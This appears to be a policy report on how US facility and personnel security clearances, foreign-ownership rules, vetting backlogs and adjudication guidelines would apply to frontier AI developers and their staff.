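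Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices abroad. Controlling a London office does not put an American company under foreign control, but the company would still have to report its foreign subsidiaries on the SF 328. It would also have to keep classified work away from staff there, since only an entity in the United States or its territories can hold a clearance. OpenAI's partnership in a large data center in Abu Dhabi is the kind of foreign contract the form covers. Companies must also report directors who are not US citizens and normally exclude them from classified information. Developers don't generally publish their directors' citizenship, so outsiders cannot tell how many would be affected.

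Frequent fundraising may cause more trouble than any single investor. MITRE found that companies had particular difficulty getting information from venture capital funds. Companies commonly asked their investors to speak with DCSA directly, which delayed the form further. Forms were often out of date by the time DCSA finished reviewing them because the business had changed. Cleared companies also have to report changes in ownership through a DCSA system that accepts no further changes until officials have approved the last one. Companies said approval could take from a few days to more than a year, and that some delayed their reports to send several changes together. A developer that closed two funding rounds in a year could be unable to report the second until officials approved the first. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by ISOO (2026), an industry representative asked for more than the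 current 30 days to report significant foreign interests.

Section 847 of a defense authorization act extends enhanced review of foreign ownership to unclassified Pentagon contracts worth $5 million or more, according to *Wiley Updates DCSA and FOCI Handbook for 2025*, a law firm's announcement. Sellers of commercial products are exempt unless a senior official decides otherwise. A developer might therefore escape review if it sold the Pentagon its standard chatbot but face it if it built a special model for the military.

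It is hard to tell whether these measures justify the burden they impose. Companies that operate under them told MITRE they often earn higher security ratings than other contractors. MITRE recommended that DCSA check this claim, and called for a study of how well the measures work and whether they are worth the expense. The burden is easier to document. One company under interim restrictions could not speak to its foreign parent to obtain commercial technology, which delayed its work for the military by more than a year.

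### Rooms and networks

A company with a facility clearance can keep classified information on its premises only if the government separately approves its storage safeguards. A company without that approval has a "non-possessing" clearance, and its staff do their classified work at a government site or another contractor's. About 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40 percent of the total, hold no classified material, according to a government audit that Jones cites. A non-possessing clearance is probably the simplest arrangement for a developer with a small classified project.

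Sensitive compartmented information must be handled in an accredited room. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, an accrediting official checks the room's walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing before anyone can use it for classified work. The official must also approve any electronic devices brought inside, so engineers normally leave their phones outside. MITRE found that approval times were unpredictable and that agencies often refused to accept rooms that other agencies had already approved. Companies then built duplicate rooms or waited for space in someone else's. MITRE recommended that agencies share rooms by default and open more government reading rooms, where companies without an accredited room could prepare bids.

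A contractor must get separate approval for a computer system before putting classified data on it, even if the system is in an approved room. Companies told MITRE that some DCSA regions would not consider a network application until officials had fully approved the room, while others let the two approvals proceed at the same time. They also reported that some officials required a full new approval for a routine operating-system upgrade. This would be a serious burden for an AI developer, which may update its software every few days.

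A developer can avoid much of this by giving its model to a cloud company that already runs approved classified networks. The cloud company's cleared staff can install and run the model, while the developer supplies updates and a few cleared engineers to fix problems. The developer would not have to build its own classified data center. But if something went wrong, most of the people who understand the model best would not be allowed to see the classified prompts and answers that caused the problem.

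### Why the training cluster stays outside

None of these approvals covers the computers a developer uses to train its commercial models, since those models are normally unclassified. If the example developer obtains a Top Secret facility clearance, clears 30 engineers and installs a copy of its model on a classified network, the original remains on the developer's own cluster. The 60 people who can move weights or disable safeguards there can still do so, including the 24 who are not US citizens. A spy who wanted the weights would have no reason to attack the classified copy, because the same weights are on the less protected cluster.

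If engineers train the classified copy further on intelligence reports, its new weights could reveal some of the reports' contents, and the government would have grounds to classify those weights. Classification would protect what the government added, but most of the model's value to a rival would still be in the unclassified original.

The requirements for a company's officials also show that the process was not designed for this problem. MITRE notes that none of the three officials who must hold clearances is expected to have expertise in cybersecurity. A company must designate an information-system security manager only if it will process classified information on a system at its own site. A developer with a non-possessing clearance could therefore meet these requirements without making any of its officials responsible for the security of its training cluster.

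A clearance could still help indirectly. The developer would have to run an insider-threat program for its cleared staff, and might extend it to other staff. Its security officer could receive classified warnings. But the developer would have to choose to apply what it learned to its commercial systems.

The government could make better security for those systems a condition of doing business with it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines a program in which developers would have to adopt secure practices and pass outside audits before federal agencies could use their models. This would address the developer's own security more directly than a facility clearance does. But the program would cover only companies that wanted federal customers, and Mitch and colleagues warn that demanding requirements could discourage developers from taking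 part.

### What is known about AI developers

Much more is public about developers' contracts than about their clearances. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, and said only people working in classified environments could use them. The same month the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks and said its own cleared staff would be involved.

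In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of technology companies to use AI on its classified networks. The group included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, but not Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

An agreement to put a model on a classified network does not prove that its developer has a facility clearance. If the developer holds the classified contract directly, the rule requires it to have one, even if only its subcontractors will see classified information. But if a cloud company holds the contract and runs the network, the developer may not need access to classified information. The announcements do not give enough detail to show which arrangement applies in each case.

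OpenAI's statement about cleared staff is stronger evidence, because a contractor's employees cannot see classified information until the government has approved the company. OpenAI therefore probably has some form of facility clearance, but its level and whether it covers the whole company or a single contract are unconfirmed. Anthropic's status is also unconfirmed. SpaceX launches classified satellites and almost certainly holds a clearance, but that does not show whether former xAI staff work under it. No public source confirms whether any of these companies operates under a FOCI agreement or has approval to store classified information at its own offices.

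Job listings offer some further clues, because the ban on advertising a facility clearance does not apply to them. AI developers have advertised positions that require Top Secret clearances, but a listing does not show that the company has filled the job, and developers have not published figures for their cleared staff. Limited clearances are even harder to trace, because the government will confirm one only to the agency that requested it.

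## Investigating the person: steps, backlogs and processing times

While DCSA reviews a company, the company can nominate the people who will do the classified work. Suppose the example developer chooses an engineer to install its model on a classified network, and the job requires a Top Secret clearance. Her case goes through initiation, in which she supplies her information, then investigation and adjudication.

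### From the form to the decision

The company's security officer first confirms that the contract requires the employee to see Top Secret information, then opens a case in DCSA's online system. The federal rule for contractors limits requests to the number of clearances the work requires and prohibits building up a reserve of cleared staff who might be useful later.

The engineer then fills in the SF-86, which is more than 100 pages long. It covers ten years of homes, schools and jobs, along with relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. A researcher who studied in two countries and attends conferences in several others could need weeks to collect the names and dates.

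The government has designed a simpler replacement for the SF-86, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which merges three older forms. In April 2026, DCSA began using it for the updates that people must submit every five years after being vetted by the agency. DCSA had collected only a few hundred completed forms by the end of June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who run the vetting reform, plans to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027. For now, new applicants should expect to fill out the SF-86.

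She also gives fingerprints, which the FBI compares with its criminal records. If the fingerprints are missing, the form is incomplete or the company has asked for the wrong level of investigation, DCSA sends the case back. This happened to 2.9 percent of cases across the government between April and June 2026, and they took an average of 12.5 days to fix.

For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly search government, police, court and credit records, and interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator always interviews the applicant and people who know her, including former colleagues and any recent ex-spouse, and checks records on her spouse or partner. In the AI industry, some of those former colleagues will work for competitors, so news of a classified project could spread even if nobody reveals what it involves.

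DCSA plans to make virtual interviews the default by 2028 and is using AI on parts of the process. An agency official quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, described software that makes very small decisions and passes them to a person. The "months to hours" in the title can only be true of some steps, because the average Top Secret investigation of a contractor's employee still takes 97 days.

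The investigator's report then goes to an adjudicator, usually also at DCSA. The agency makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, by its own count in *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). The adjudicator may approve the engineer, ask for more information or begin the denial process. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer on average than the investigation. ClearanceJobs divides the 243 days for a Top Secret case into 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret case takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Hiring more investigators would therefore not shorten the longest phase.

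### What the official times measure

Official processing times for the same clearance can differ threefold or more, depending on which phases and cases they include. The older measure, which Congress established in 2004, averages the fastest 90% of cases. In 2026 the government began averaging all cases, which makes the process look slower even if nothing has changed. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives contractors' times for late 2025 under the older method. The table compares them with the newer figures.

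| Cases | What the figure covers | Top Secret or equivalent | Secret or equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, mid-2026 | All phases, all cases | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors, October–December 2025 | All phases, fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, January–March 2026 | All phases, fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |
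| DCSA, April–June 2026 | Investigation only, all cases | 82 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA, April–June 2026 | Investigation only, fastest 90% | 67 days | 49 days | Performance Accountability Council |

The government aims to complete the whole process in 75 days for the higher clearance level and 40 days for the lower. An AI company should plan around the first row, which covers contractors and includes the slow cases.

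Contractors also wait longer than the government-wide average. In the last quarter of 2025, the only recent quarter with figures for both calculated by the same method, the government-wide average was 205 days for Top Secret and 92 days for Secret. Contractors waited 11 percent longer for Top Secret and 70 percent longer for Secret.

Even these figures may leave out some of the wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) counts from when an agency begins collecting information from the applicant. But officials who oversee clearances told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that they start counting when the applicant submits the form. Counting from submission excludes the weeks our engineer spends on her SF-86.

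Older figures have a more serious fault. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 42 timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, mostly because of one mistake at DCSA. To calculate the average for the fastest 90 percent, DCSA should have removed the slowest tenth of cases overall, then averaged each phase across the rest. Instead it removed the slowest tenth separately for each phase, which excluded more of the delays. One agency's initiation phase appeared to take 28 days when the correct figure was 36. DCSA made this mistake from 2020 until it changed its method for fiscal year 2025, so much of the timeliness data the government gave Congress and the public in those years made the process look faster than it was.

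### The backlog since 2018

DCSA's inventory is the number of investigations it has open. Some are always open, so a large inventory is not necessarily a backlog, but processing times usually lengthen when new cases arrive faster than investigators can close them.

The inventory peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). It had grown after 2014, when the government declined to renew its contracts with USIS, the private company that carried out the largest share of investigations. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA Reports Improvements in Security Clearance Processing* says that by about 2020 the inventory had fallen to 205,000, which DCSA called its "steady state," and the average Top Secret investigation had dropped from a high of 411 days to 79. Part of the improvement came from moving people due for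 reinvestigation into automated checks. The 79-day figure may also be too low, because DCSA had by then begun using the method that GAO later found to be faulty.

The improvement did not last. Average times for Top Secret clearances rose from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, and the inventory was back above 290,000 by September 2024. DCSA announced that its director had approved a set of "quick wins" from an internal team in December 2024. Smith (2025) reported that the inventory had fallen to 222,700 by April 2025, and it fell to about 100,000 in January 2026. Investigations also became faster. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations took an average of 57 days by the end of March 2026, a speed DCSA and its predecessors had last approached in 2012.

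The council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) credits DCSA's reforms for the recovery. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 probably also helped, because fewer new employees meant fewer new cases. Demand, including from contractors, began to rise again in February 2026, and the inventory rose with it.

By the end of June the inventory was 121,000 by the council's main count and more than 152,000 in its supplement. The council doesn't reconcile the two, but the supplement mentions 27,000 follow-up investigations of people who already hold clearances, which would account for most of the gap. Before 2022 the inventory included reinvestigations, so the fall from 725,000 to 100,000 partly reflects a change in what the government counts.

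At a House hearing in February 2026, Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, said the agency had taken on so many extra missions that it failed at its main one. EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up* quotes his testimony.

### Trusted Workforce 2.0

The government began its reform of personnel vetting, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018, while the backlog was at its worst. The reform replaces five levels of investigation with three:

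- The Low Tier covers low-risk jobs, and passes for entering buildings or using computer systems.
- The Moderate Tier covers Confidential and Secret clearances, the Energy Department's L authorization, and public trust jobs of moderate risk.
- The High Tier covers Top Secret clearances, compartmented information, the Q authorization, and public trust jobs of high risk.

The same investigation can support either a clearance or a public trust decision, so the government could in principle conduct a High Tier investigation of someone who guards unclassified model weights without granting a clearance. It would still need legal authority to conduct such investigations of a private company's staff.

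Agencies are only beginning to use the new tiers. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the council expects every investigating agency to offer the tiers by the end of September 2027. An AI engineer whose case goes to DCSA today will probably still get the older type of investigation.

#### Continuous vetting

The reform has gone further in changing what happens after the clearance decision. The government used to reinvestigate people once every several years, so someone who ran up gambling debts soon after approval might not have to discuss them with an investigator for years. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now relies on the automated checks of continuous vetting.

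If police arrest the engineer after DCSA has enrolled her, for example, an FBI service called Rap Back can match her stored fingerprints and send an alert. Staff then check that the alert concerns the right person and whether she or her employer has already reported the event. They may close the alert, ask her to explain or open a further investigation, which can lead to a new decision on her eligibility. Finding arrests and debts does not establish whether the system also finds people who mean harm.

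Continuous vetting has also created more work for investigators. *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to the February hearing (Czyz, 2026), reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. The council lists these investigations among the reasons the inventory rose and warns that the increase could slow background investigations. Continuous vetting could therefore delay clearances for an AI company's new employees.

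Contractors account for about 984,000 enrollments, roughly a quarter of the people DCSA monitors at the current stage of the program. They complain that they cannot find out how long a continuous vetting alert will take to resolve. An employee may keep working while an alert is open, but it can stop her from moving to another contract or a more restricted program. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA was gathering more information on how it manages and resolves alerts. Company representatives also asked DCSA to involve security officers earlier, because investigators sometimes try to reach an employee directly when her employer would know how to find her.

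#### Moving a clearance between agencies

An AI company can avoid most of the wait by hiring someone who is already cleared. An official at the receiving agency looks up the person's record and decides whether to accept the earlier decision at the same or a lower level. The government calls accepting another agency's decision "reciprocity," and under the reform it calls the process "transfer of trust." Someone who has been away from government work for more than five years must repeat initial vetting.

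DCSA now authorizes transfers within the Pentagon in up to two days. Its former director, David Cattler, told an earlier House hearing that transfers took 65 days in 2020, as The Cipher Brief's *A Background Check Logjam Is a National Security Problem* reports. An engineer who leaves a defense contractor for the example developer's Pentagon project could therefore start within days if the developer has its own facility clearance.

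Transfers elsewhere are less predictable. At the same hearing, Representative Kweisi Mfume cited a GAO survey in which more than half of 31 agencies did not trust other agencies' vetting and felt they had to repeat some of it. GAO also found that the government lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's decisions. In July 2026 GAO again recommended better computer systems for reciprocity and checks on the reliability of agencies' data. If a developer's staff work for both the Pentagon and the Energy Department, the Energy Department may take longer to accept a Pentagon decision than another part of the Pentagon would.

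### The computer system behind the reform

Much of the reform depends on a computer system called National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). The Pentagon began developing it in 2016, a year after intruders stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from another agency. The Pentagon expected to finish in 2019. After DCSA missed several later targets, it paused the work in early 2024, then decided to modernize the old systems instead of building an entirely new one. The Pentagon now aims to finish the modernization by the end of fiscal year 2027 and retire the old infrastructure the year after.

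From 2017 to 2024 the Pentagon spent $2.4 billion, about $1.1 billion of it on developing NBIS and the rest on keeping older systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz testified that GAO considers this new cost estimate reliable, unlike the one it reviewed in 2023.

GAO does not consider the schedule reliable. DCSA has not identified the program's critical path, the sequence of tasks in which any delay would postpone the finish, or calculated how likely it is to meet its dates. Program officials replied that they develop software in short stages, which a critical path would misrepresent. The program's history lends weight to GAO's objection. At least 46 percent of the reform's milestones that depend on NBIS moved to later dates between April 2025 and January 2026, and the council has postponed completion of the whole reform from 2026 to 2028.

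An applicant at an AI company will notice the delay mostly because some steps are still manual. The council wants NBIS to decide simple cases automatically so that adjudicators can concentrate on difficult ones, which matters for contractors because their cases spend the most time in adjudication. The system's security also matters to them, because a foreign intelligence service would find completed SF-86s very useful for recruiting someone with access to model weights. GAO has made separate recommendations for improving NBIS's cybersecurity.

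### Starting early, and waiting longer

The engineer may not have to wait for the final decision. DCSA routinely considers contractors' employees for interim eligibility once it has a clean questionnaire, fingerprint results and proof of citizenship. An interim Secret or Top Secret clearance lets her begin most classified work at that level while the investigation continues, but an interim Top Secret clearance allows access to the Energy Department's Restricted Data only up to the Secret level. DCSA can withdraw an interim clearance at any time if the investigation turns up a problem, and she cannot appeal a refusal to grant one.

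An applicant with many foreign relatives, past drug use or large debts is less likely to get interim eligibility, because a reviewer who has seen only the form cannot tell how serious these are. AI researchers often have foreign colleagues and family, so a company would be unwise to assume when staffing a project that everyone will start early.

The council's figures can make early starts look more common than they are for contractors. It estimates that about 80 percent of workers begin before their final decision, after a preliminary check that recently averaged 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones. But only about half of agencies supplied data for the 80 percent estimate, which concerns permission to begin work. Our engineer doesn't need the government's permission to work at the example developer, but she does need it to see classified information. The council does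 not report how often or how quickly contractors receive interim eligibility for that access.

Some applicants must keep waiting after the final decision because access to compartmented information needs separate approval. The CIA and the National Security Agency can also carry out their own investigations, and they usually require a polygraph, which depends on an examiner being available and may lead to a second session. The council's reports don't include times for compartmented access or polygraphs, so 243 days is best read as the average time to Top Secret eligibility, with an unknown further delay for staff who will work with the intelligence agencies.

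### Submitting 240 people at once

Suppose a new law required a Top Secret clearance for all 400 people in the example developer's top two groups, and gave them a sponsor. Of these, 240 are US citizens, and the company submits all 240 applications on the same day. Assume that the company already has a facility clearance, that all 240 people are eventually approved, and that none receives interim eligibility.

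The average of 243 days does not show when half of them could start, because a small number of very slow cases raises it. The figures for investigations alone give some idea of how much. Top Secret-level investigations averaged 82 days over all cases and 67 over the fastest 90 percent. A lognormal distribution, a standard curve for quantities with a long tail of high values, reproduces that gap if its spread, σ, is about 0.65. If contractors' total times vary to the same degree:

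- Half could start after 243 × e^(−σ²/2), or about 197 days.
- Ninety percent could start after 197 × e^(1.28σ), or about 452 days.

The same method gives a spread of about 0.53 for Secret cases.

| Clearance | 120 people could start | 216 people could start |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | After about 197 days | After about 452 days |
| Secret | After about 171 days | After about 338 days |

The first column is more certain than the second. If Top Secret cases varied less, with a spread of 0.4, half of the people would start within 224 days and 90 percent within 374. Under either assumption, the company would wait more than six months for half of its people to start and at least a year for 90 percent to start.

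Developers release new models much faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about one every three months. At that rate, the example developer would release two models before half of the 240 could start, and four or five before 90 percent could. Much of what an engineer knows about one model applies to the next, so she would still be useful after the delay. But if the government wanted her to help test a particular model against classified information before its release, the company would have to submit her name before it finished training the model. The rule against building up a reserve of cleared staff makes that difficult unless the contract already covers future models.

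If DCSA granted interim eligibility to half of the 240 people within a month, those 120 could start most of their work more than five months sooner than calculated. The final decisions would take just as long.

The example developer's 240 applicants would hardly affect anyone else's wait. In fiscal year 2025 the government's caseload included 142,800 Top Secret investigations and 426,400 Secret ones. The 240 applicants would add less than 0.2 percent to the Top Secret total, or about 15 hours' worth of cases at the average rate, so submitting fewer people would not speed up the company's own cases much. Government agencies can be in a similar position. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a group of almost the same size waiting to join the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American companies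 from hackers.

Ten developers with 4,000 staff each would add less than 2 percent to a year's Top Secret investigations if each submitted 240 people. AI companies could strain the system only if the government tried to vet nearly everyone who works for them. Investigating all 40,000 staff at the Top Secret level would equal 28 percent of a year's Top Secret investigations.

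## How eligibility is decided and how technology workers fare

The estimate of when the example developer's 240 applicants could start work assumed that the government would eventually approve all of them, but an adjudicator could refuse any of them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets clearance policy for the whole government. Its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, allows approval only when access is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States," and any doubt counts against the applicant.

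Clearance decisions resolve doubt against the applicant, unlike criminal trials, where doubt about guilt must lead to an acquittal. A denial is therefore not a finding that the applicant has done anything wrong. An engineer whose brother works for a foreign intelligence service could be refused because that service might one day make demands of her.

SEAD 4 took effect in June 2017. It had not changed by May 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's article *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026). The Department of Energy uses the same guidelines for access to nuclear secrets.

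### The thirteen guidelines

Each guideline explains a concern, then lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may mitigate the concern. The examples below are a small selection.

| Guideline | What could count against an applicant | What could count in their favor |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Supporting espionage or sabotage against the United States | Leaving a group on learning of its unlawful aims |
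| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad whom a foreign state could use to apply pressure | Deep, long-standing ties to the United States |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | Foreign citizenship that comes only from birth or parents |
| D. Sexual behavior | Behavior that invites blackmail | Behavior that is private, consensual and discreet |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire | Correcting the lie before anyone raises it |
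| F. Finances | Unpaid debts, or wealth that no known income explains | A repayment plan, or proof of a lawful source |
| G. Alcohol | Drunk driving, or drinking on the job | Successful treatment and changed habits |
| H. Drugs | Illegal use | A pattern of abstinence |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgment | Treatment that controls it |
| J. Criminal conduct | Evidence of a crime, even without a charge | Years without another offense |
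| K. Protected information | Leaking or mishandling secrets | An accidental breach, promptly reported |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign organization | A security office's finding that there is no conflict |
| M. Information technology | Breaking into a computer system | Minor misuse meant only to get work done |

The adjudicator then makes what SEAD 4 calls a whole-person judgment. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) explains that this judgment considers all reliable information about the person, favorable and unfavorable. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motive, any rehabilitation, and the chance that the conduct will recur. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a denial.

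SEAD 4 sets almost no numerical thresholds. It doesn't specify how much debt is too much, how many months must pass after drug use, or how many foreign relatives an applicant may have. Adjudicators can therefore consider unusual circumstances, but applicants struggle to predict the decision.

An adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning, or attach conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. A conditional approval lets an engineer start work, but another agency may not accept it if she later changes projects.

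### Drugs

California has legalized marijuana, and the federal government has partly relaxed its rules, so staff at AI companies could easily misjudge how drug use affects a clearance.

In April 2026 the Justice Department moved some marijuana products from Schedule I, the most restricted category of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. The change covers medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and products regulated under a state medical license. Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I while the government held a hearing on rescheduling the rest. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that both sides had filed their closing arguments by early November and were waiting for the judge. Opponents have also asked a federal appeals court to undo the April change. Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reports that the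 proposed schedule for that case runs into February 2027.

Arnold & Porter concludes that none of this helps clearance holders, because SEAD 4 covers drugs in all five schedules. In the firm's view, even medical marijuana remains off limits. But a drug's schedule alone doesn't settle the question, because SEAD 4 addresses illegal use and misuse, and people with prescriptions lawfully take ketamine and testosterone, which are also in Schedule III. The answer depends on whether federal law now treats someone who buys marijuana with a state medical card as a lawful user. An engineer who needs a clearance would be unwise to test this, because the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who unlawfully uses a controlled substance, and agencies cannot waive that ban.

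Past use is much easier to overcome. Adjudicators consider how recently and how often someone used marijuana and whether they intend to continue, according to ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Reclassification and Security Clearances* (2026). A researcher who smoked it occasionally in graduate school, stopped two years ago and signs a promise to abstain has a reasonable case. Her case would be weaker if she had used it while holding a clearance or said she would start again when the project ended.

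Psychedelics remain more restricted. *What the Marijuana Rescheduling Order Means for Psychedelics* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the April order left psilocybin, MDMA and ibogaine in Schedule I, and that the government moved marijuana quickly by relying on a drug treaty that does not cover psychedelics. A separate executive order directed agencies to speed up research and review but approved no drug (National Law Review, *Psychedelics and the Executive Order*).

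That could change soon for some patients. Compass Pathways has applied for approval of a psilocybin treatment for depression and hopes to begin sales in the first half of 2027. Even if the FDA approves it, federal and state authorities must reschedule the drug before it can be sold, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. A patient who then took it on prescription would presumably be a lawful user, but a colleague who took mushrooms to concentrate better would still be an unlawful one.

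SEAD 4's list of conduct that could expose someone to pressure includes activities abroad that are legal where they take place but illegal in the United States. For example, an applicant who attended a psilocybin retreat in Jamaica might have to explain it.

### Foreign ties and second passports

Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator decides whether a US citizen's relationship with family or friends abroad creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation. Having such a relationship is not disqualifying by itself. The risk depends partly on whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets. An engineer who calls her mother in Beijing every week would have a much harder case than one who calls her mother in Toronto just as often. The first engineer could argue that her mother's position makes pressure unlikely, or that her own ties to the United States are strong enough for her to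 resist it.

Some of the listed conditions could affect AI staff who have done nothing unusual. One is evidence that people from a foreign country are trying to make the applicant more vulnerable to exploitation. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to approach engineers at frontier developers, so an engineer could become harder to clear because one of them had targeted her. Another is living with someone who increases the risk of foreign pressure. This applies regardless of the housemate's citizenship, so a young researcher with five housemates may have to answer questions about all of them.

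A second citizenship does not by itself disqualify someone. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) reported that SEAD 4 also let clearance holders throughout the government keep foreign passports, extending a policy that had previously applied only to compartmented information. They must disclose the foreign passport when required and use their American one to enter and leave the United States.

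The rule on acquiring a new citizenship is less clear. SEAD 4 lists this among the facts that may disqualify someone, but also says it is not disqualifying unless it conflicts with American interests or the person tries to hide it. An engineer who has bought a second citizenship as a precaution should be ready to explain why.

### Equity, cryptocurrency and foreign investments

Staff at leading AI developers may own shares worth millions of dollars. SEAD 4 sets no limit on wealth, but treats unexplained wealth as a possible sign of crime, including espionage. An engineer whose money came from her employer's shares can usually show this with grant letters, sale records and tax returns.

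Tax on those shares is more likely to cause trouble. Someone who uses stock options to buy shares in a private company can owe tax on them before she can sell any. Failing to pay could disqualify her, even if her shares are worth a lot. Agreeing to a payment plan with the tax authorities and keeping to it counts in her favor.

SEAD 4 never mentions cryptocurrency, so adjudicators have to apply the general rules. They can ask where the money came from and whether the owner paid tax on any gains. Large holdings at an exchange based abroad could also count as a foreign financial interest.

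Foreign investments matter if they are large enough to influence the owner. An engineer who used to work for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and still holds much of her wealth in its shares would have a serious problem. A retirement fund that includes some European companies would not normally matter.

### Side projects and former employers

The guideline on outside activities covers paid or volunteer work for any foreign person or organization, and for any organization, including an American one, that analyzes or publishes material on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. It could apply to an engineer who advises a Canadian start-up or writes about AI policy for a Washington think tank. She can resolve the concern by having a security office review the activity, or by giving it up if the office objects. Most people would therefore probably keep their clearance,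 even if they had to give up the side project.

Guideline K, on protected information, covers companies' secrets as well as the government's. An adjudicator could hold it against an engineer if she copied a former employer's unclassified code to her own laptop before joining a competitor. This makes the guideline useful to AI developers that design their own vetting. The tiered plan in Just Security includes foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors to weigh for the most sensitive roles. A record of taking trade secrets from a previous employer seems at least as relevant.

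Many engineers have broken a rule about computers. Under SEAD 4, unauthorized entry into a system is a serious concern, but someone who broke into a school network at 15 can cite her age at the time and the years that have passed since. An engineer who installed unapproved software to finish a job can argue that the misuse was minor and only meant to make work more efficient.

Dishonesty about any of this is often worse than the original conduct. SEAD 4 says that refusing to cooperate or to answer lawful questions truthfully will normally lead to an unfavorable decision, stronger language than it uses for most other problems. An applicant who lies today about using marijuana two years ago raises a new question about her character, even though the drug use itself may no longer matter much. She can reduce the damage by correcting her answer before an investigator confronts her.

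The conduct guideline also covers breaking a written promise to an employer. An AI researcher who violated a confidentiality agreement to warn the public about a dangerous model might therefore have to defend that decision. Her motive would be one of the factors in the whole-person judgment, but SEAD 4 doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

### Mental-health treatment

SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to draw any negative inference solely from mental-health counseling, despite a common belief that seeing a therapist will lead to the loss of a clearance. The SF-86 includes questions about matters such as hospitalization, court-ordered treatment and certain serious diagnoses, but not about routine counseling.

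Adjudicators consider whether a mental-health condition impairs an applicant's judgment or reliability. SEAD 4 says they should consult a mental-health professional acceptable to the government. Hospitalization and failure to follow prescribed treatment can both count against an applicant, while effective treatment counts in the applicant's favor. An engineer who takes antidepressants as prescribed is therefore in a better position than one with the same illness who stops taking them against medical advice.

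Denials based solely on a psychological condition are extremely rare. DCSA reported fewer than 100 among millions of decisions from 2012 to 2020. That figure excludes cases in which a psychological condition was one of several problems. It also doesn't measure how many people avoided treatment, or never applied, because they overestimated the risk of denial.

### Appealing a denial

Contractors' employees have a right to a hearing largely because of the case of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who managed a defense company. In 1953 the Navy revoked his clearance because of alleged links to communists, and he lost his job without being able to question the informants against him. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded the next year with Executive Order 10865, which gave applicants the right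 to answer the case against them.

The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) puts that order into practice. An engineer whom DCSA proposes to refuse would go through these steps:

1. She receives a statement of reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits.
2. She replies in writing and under oath, normally within 20 days. She admits or denies each allegation and can ask for a hearing.
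3. If she wants a hearing, she appears before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). She can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine people who have given evidence against her. A government lawyer argues the other side. If she doesn't want a hearing, the judge decides from the documents.
4. The judge issues a written decision. The government has to prove any facts that she disputes, but she has to persuade the judge that she deserves a clearance in spite of them.
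5. The losing side can appeal to a board of administrative judges. The board looks for errors in the first decision and does not accept new evidence.

If she loses, she normally has to wait a year before applying again. Courts rarely second-guess the government's judgment.

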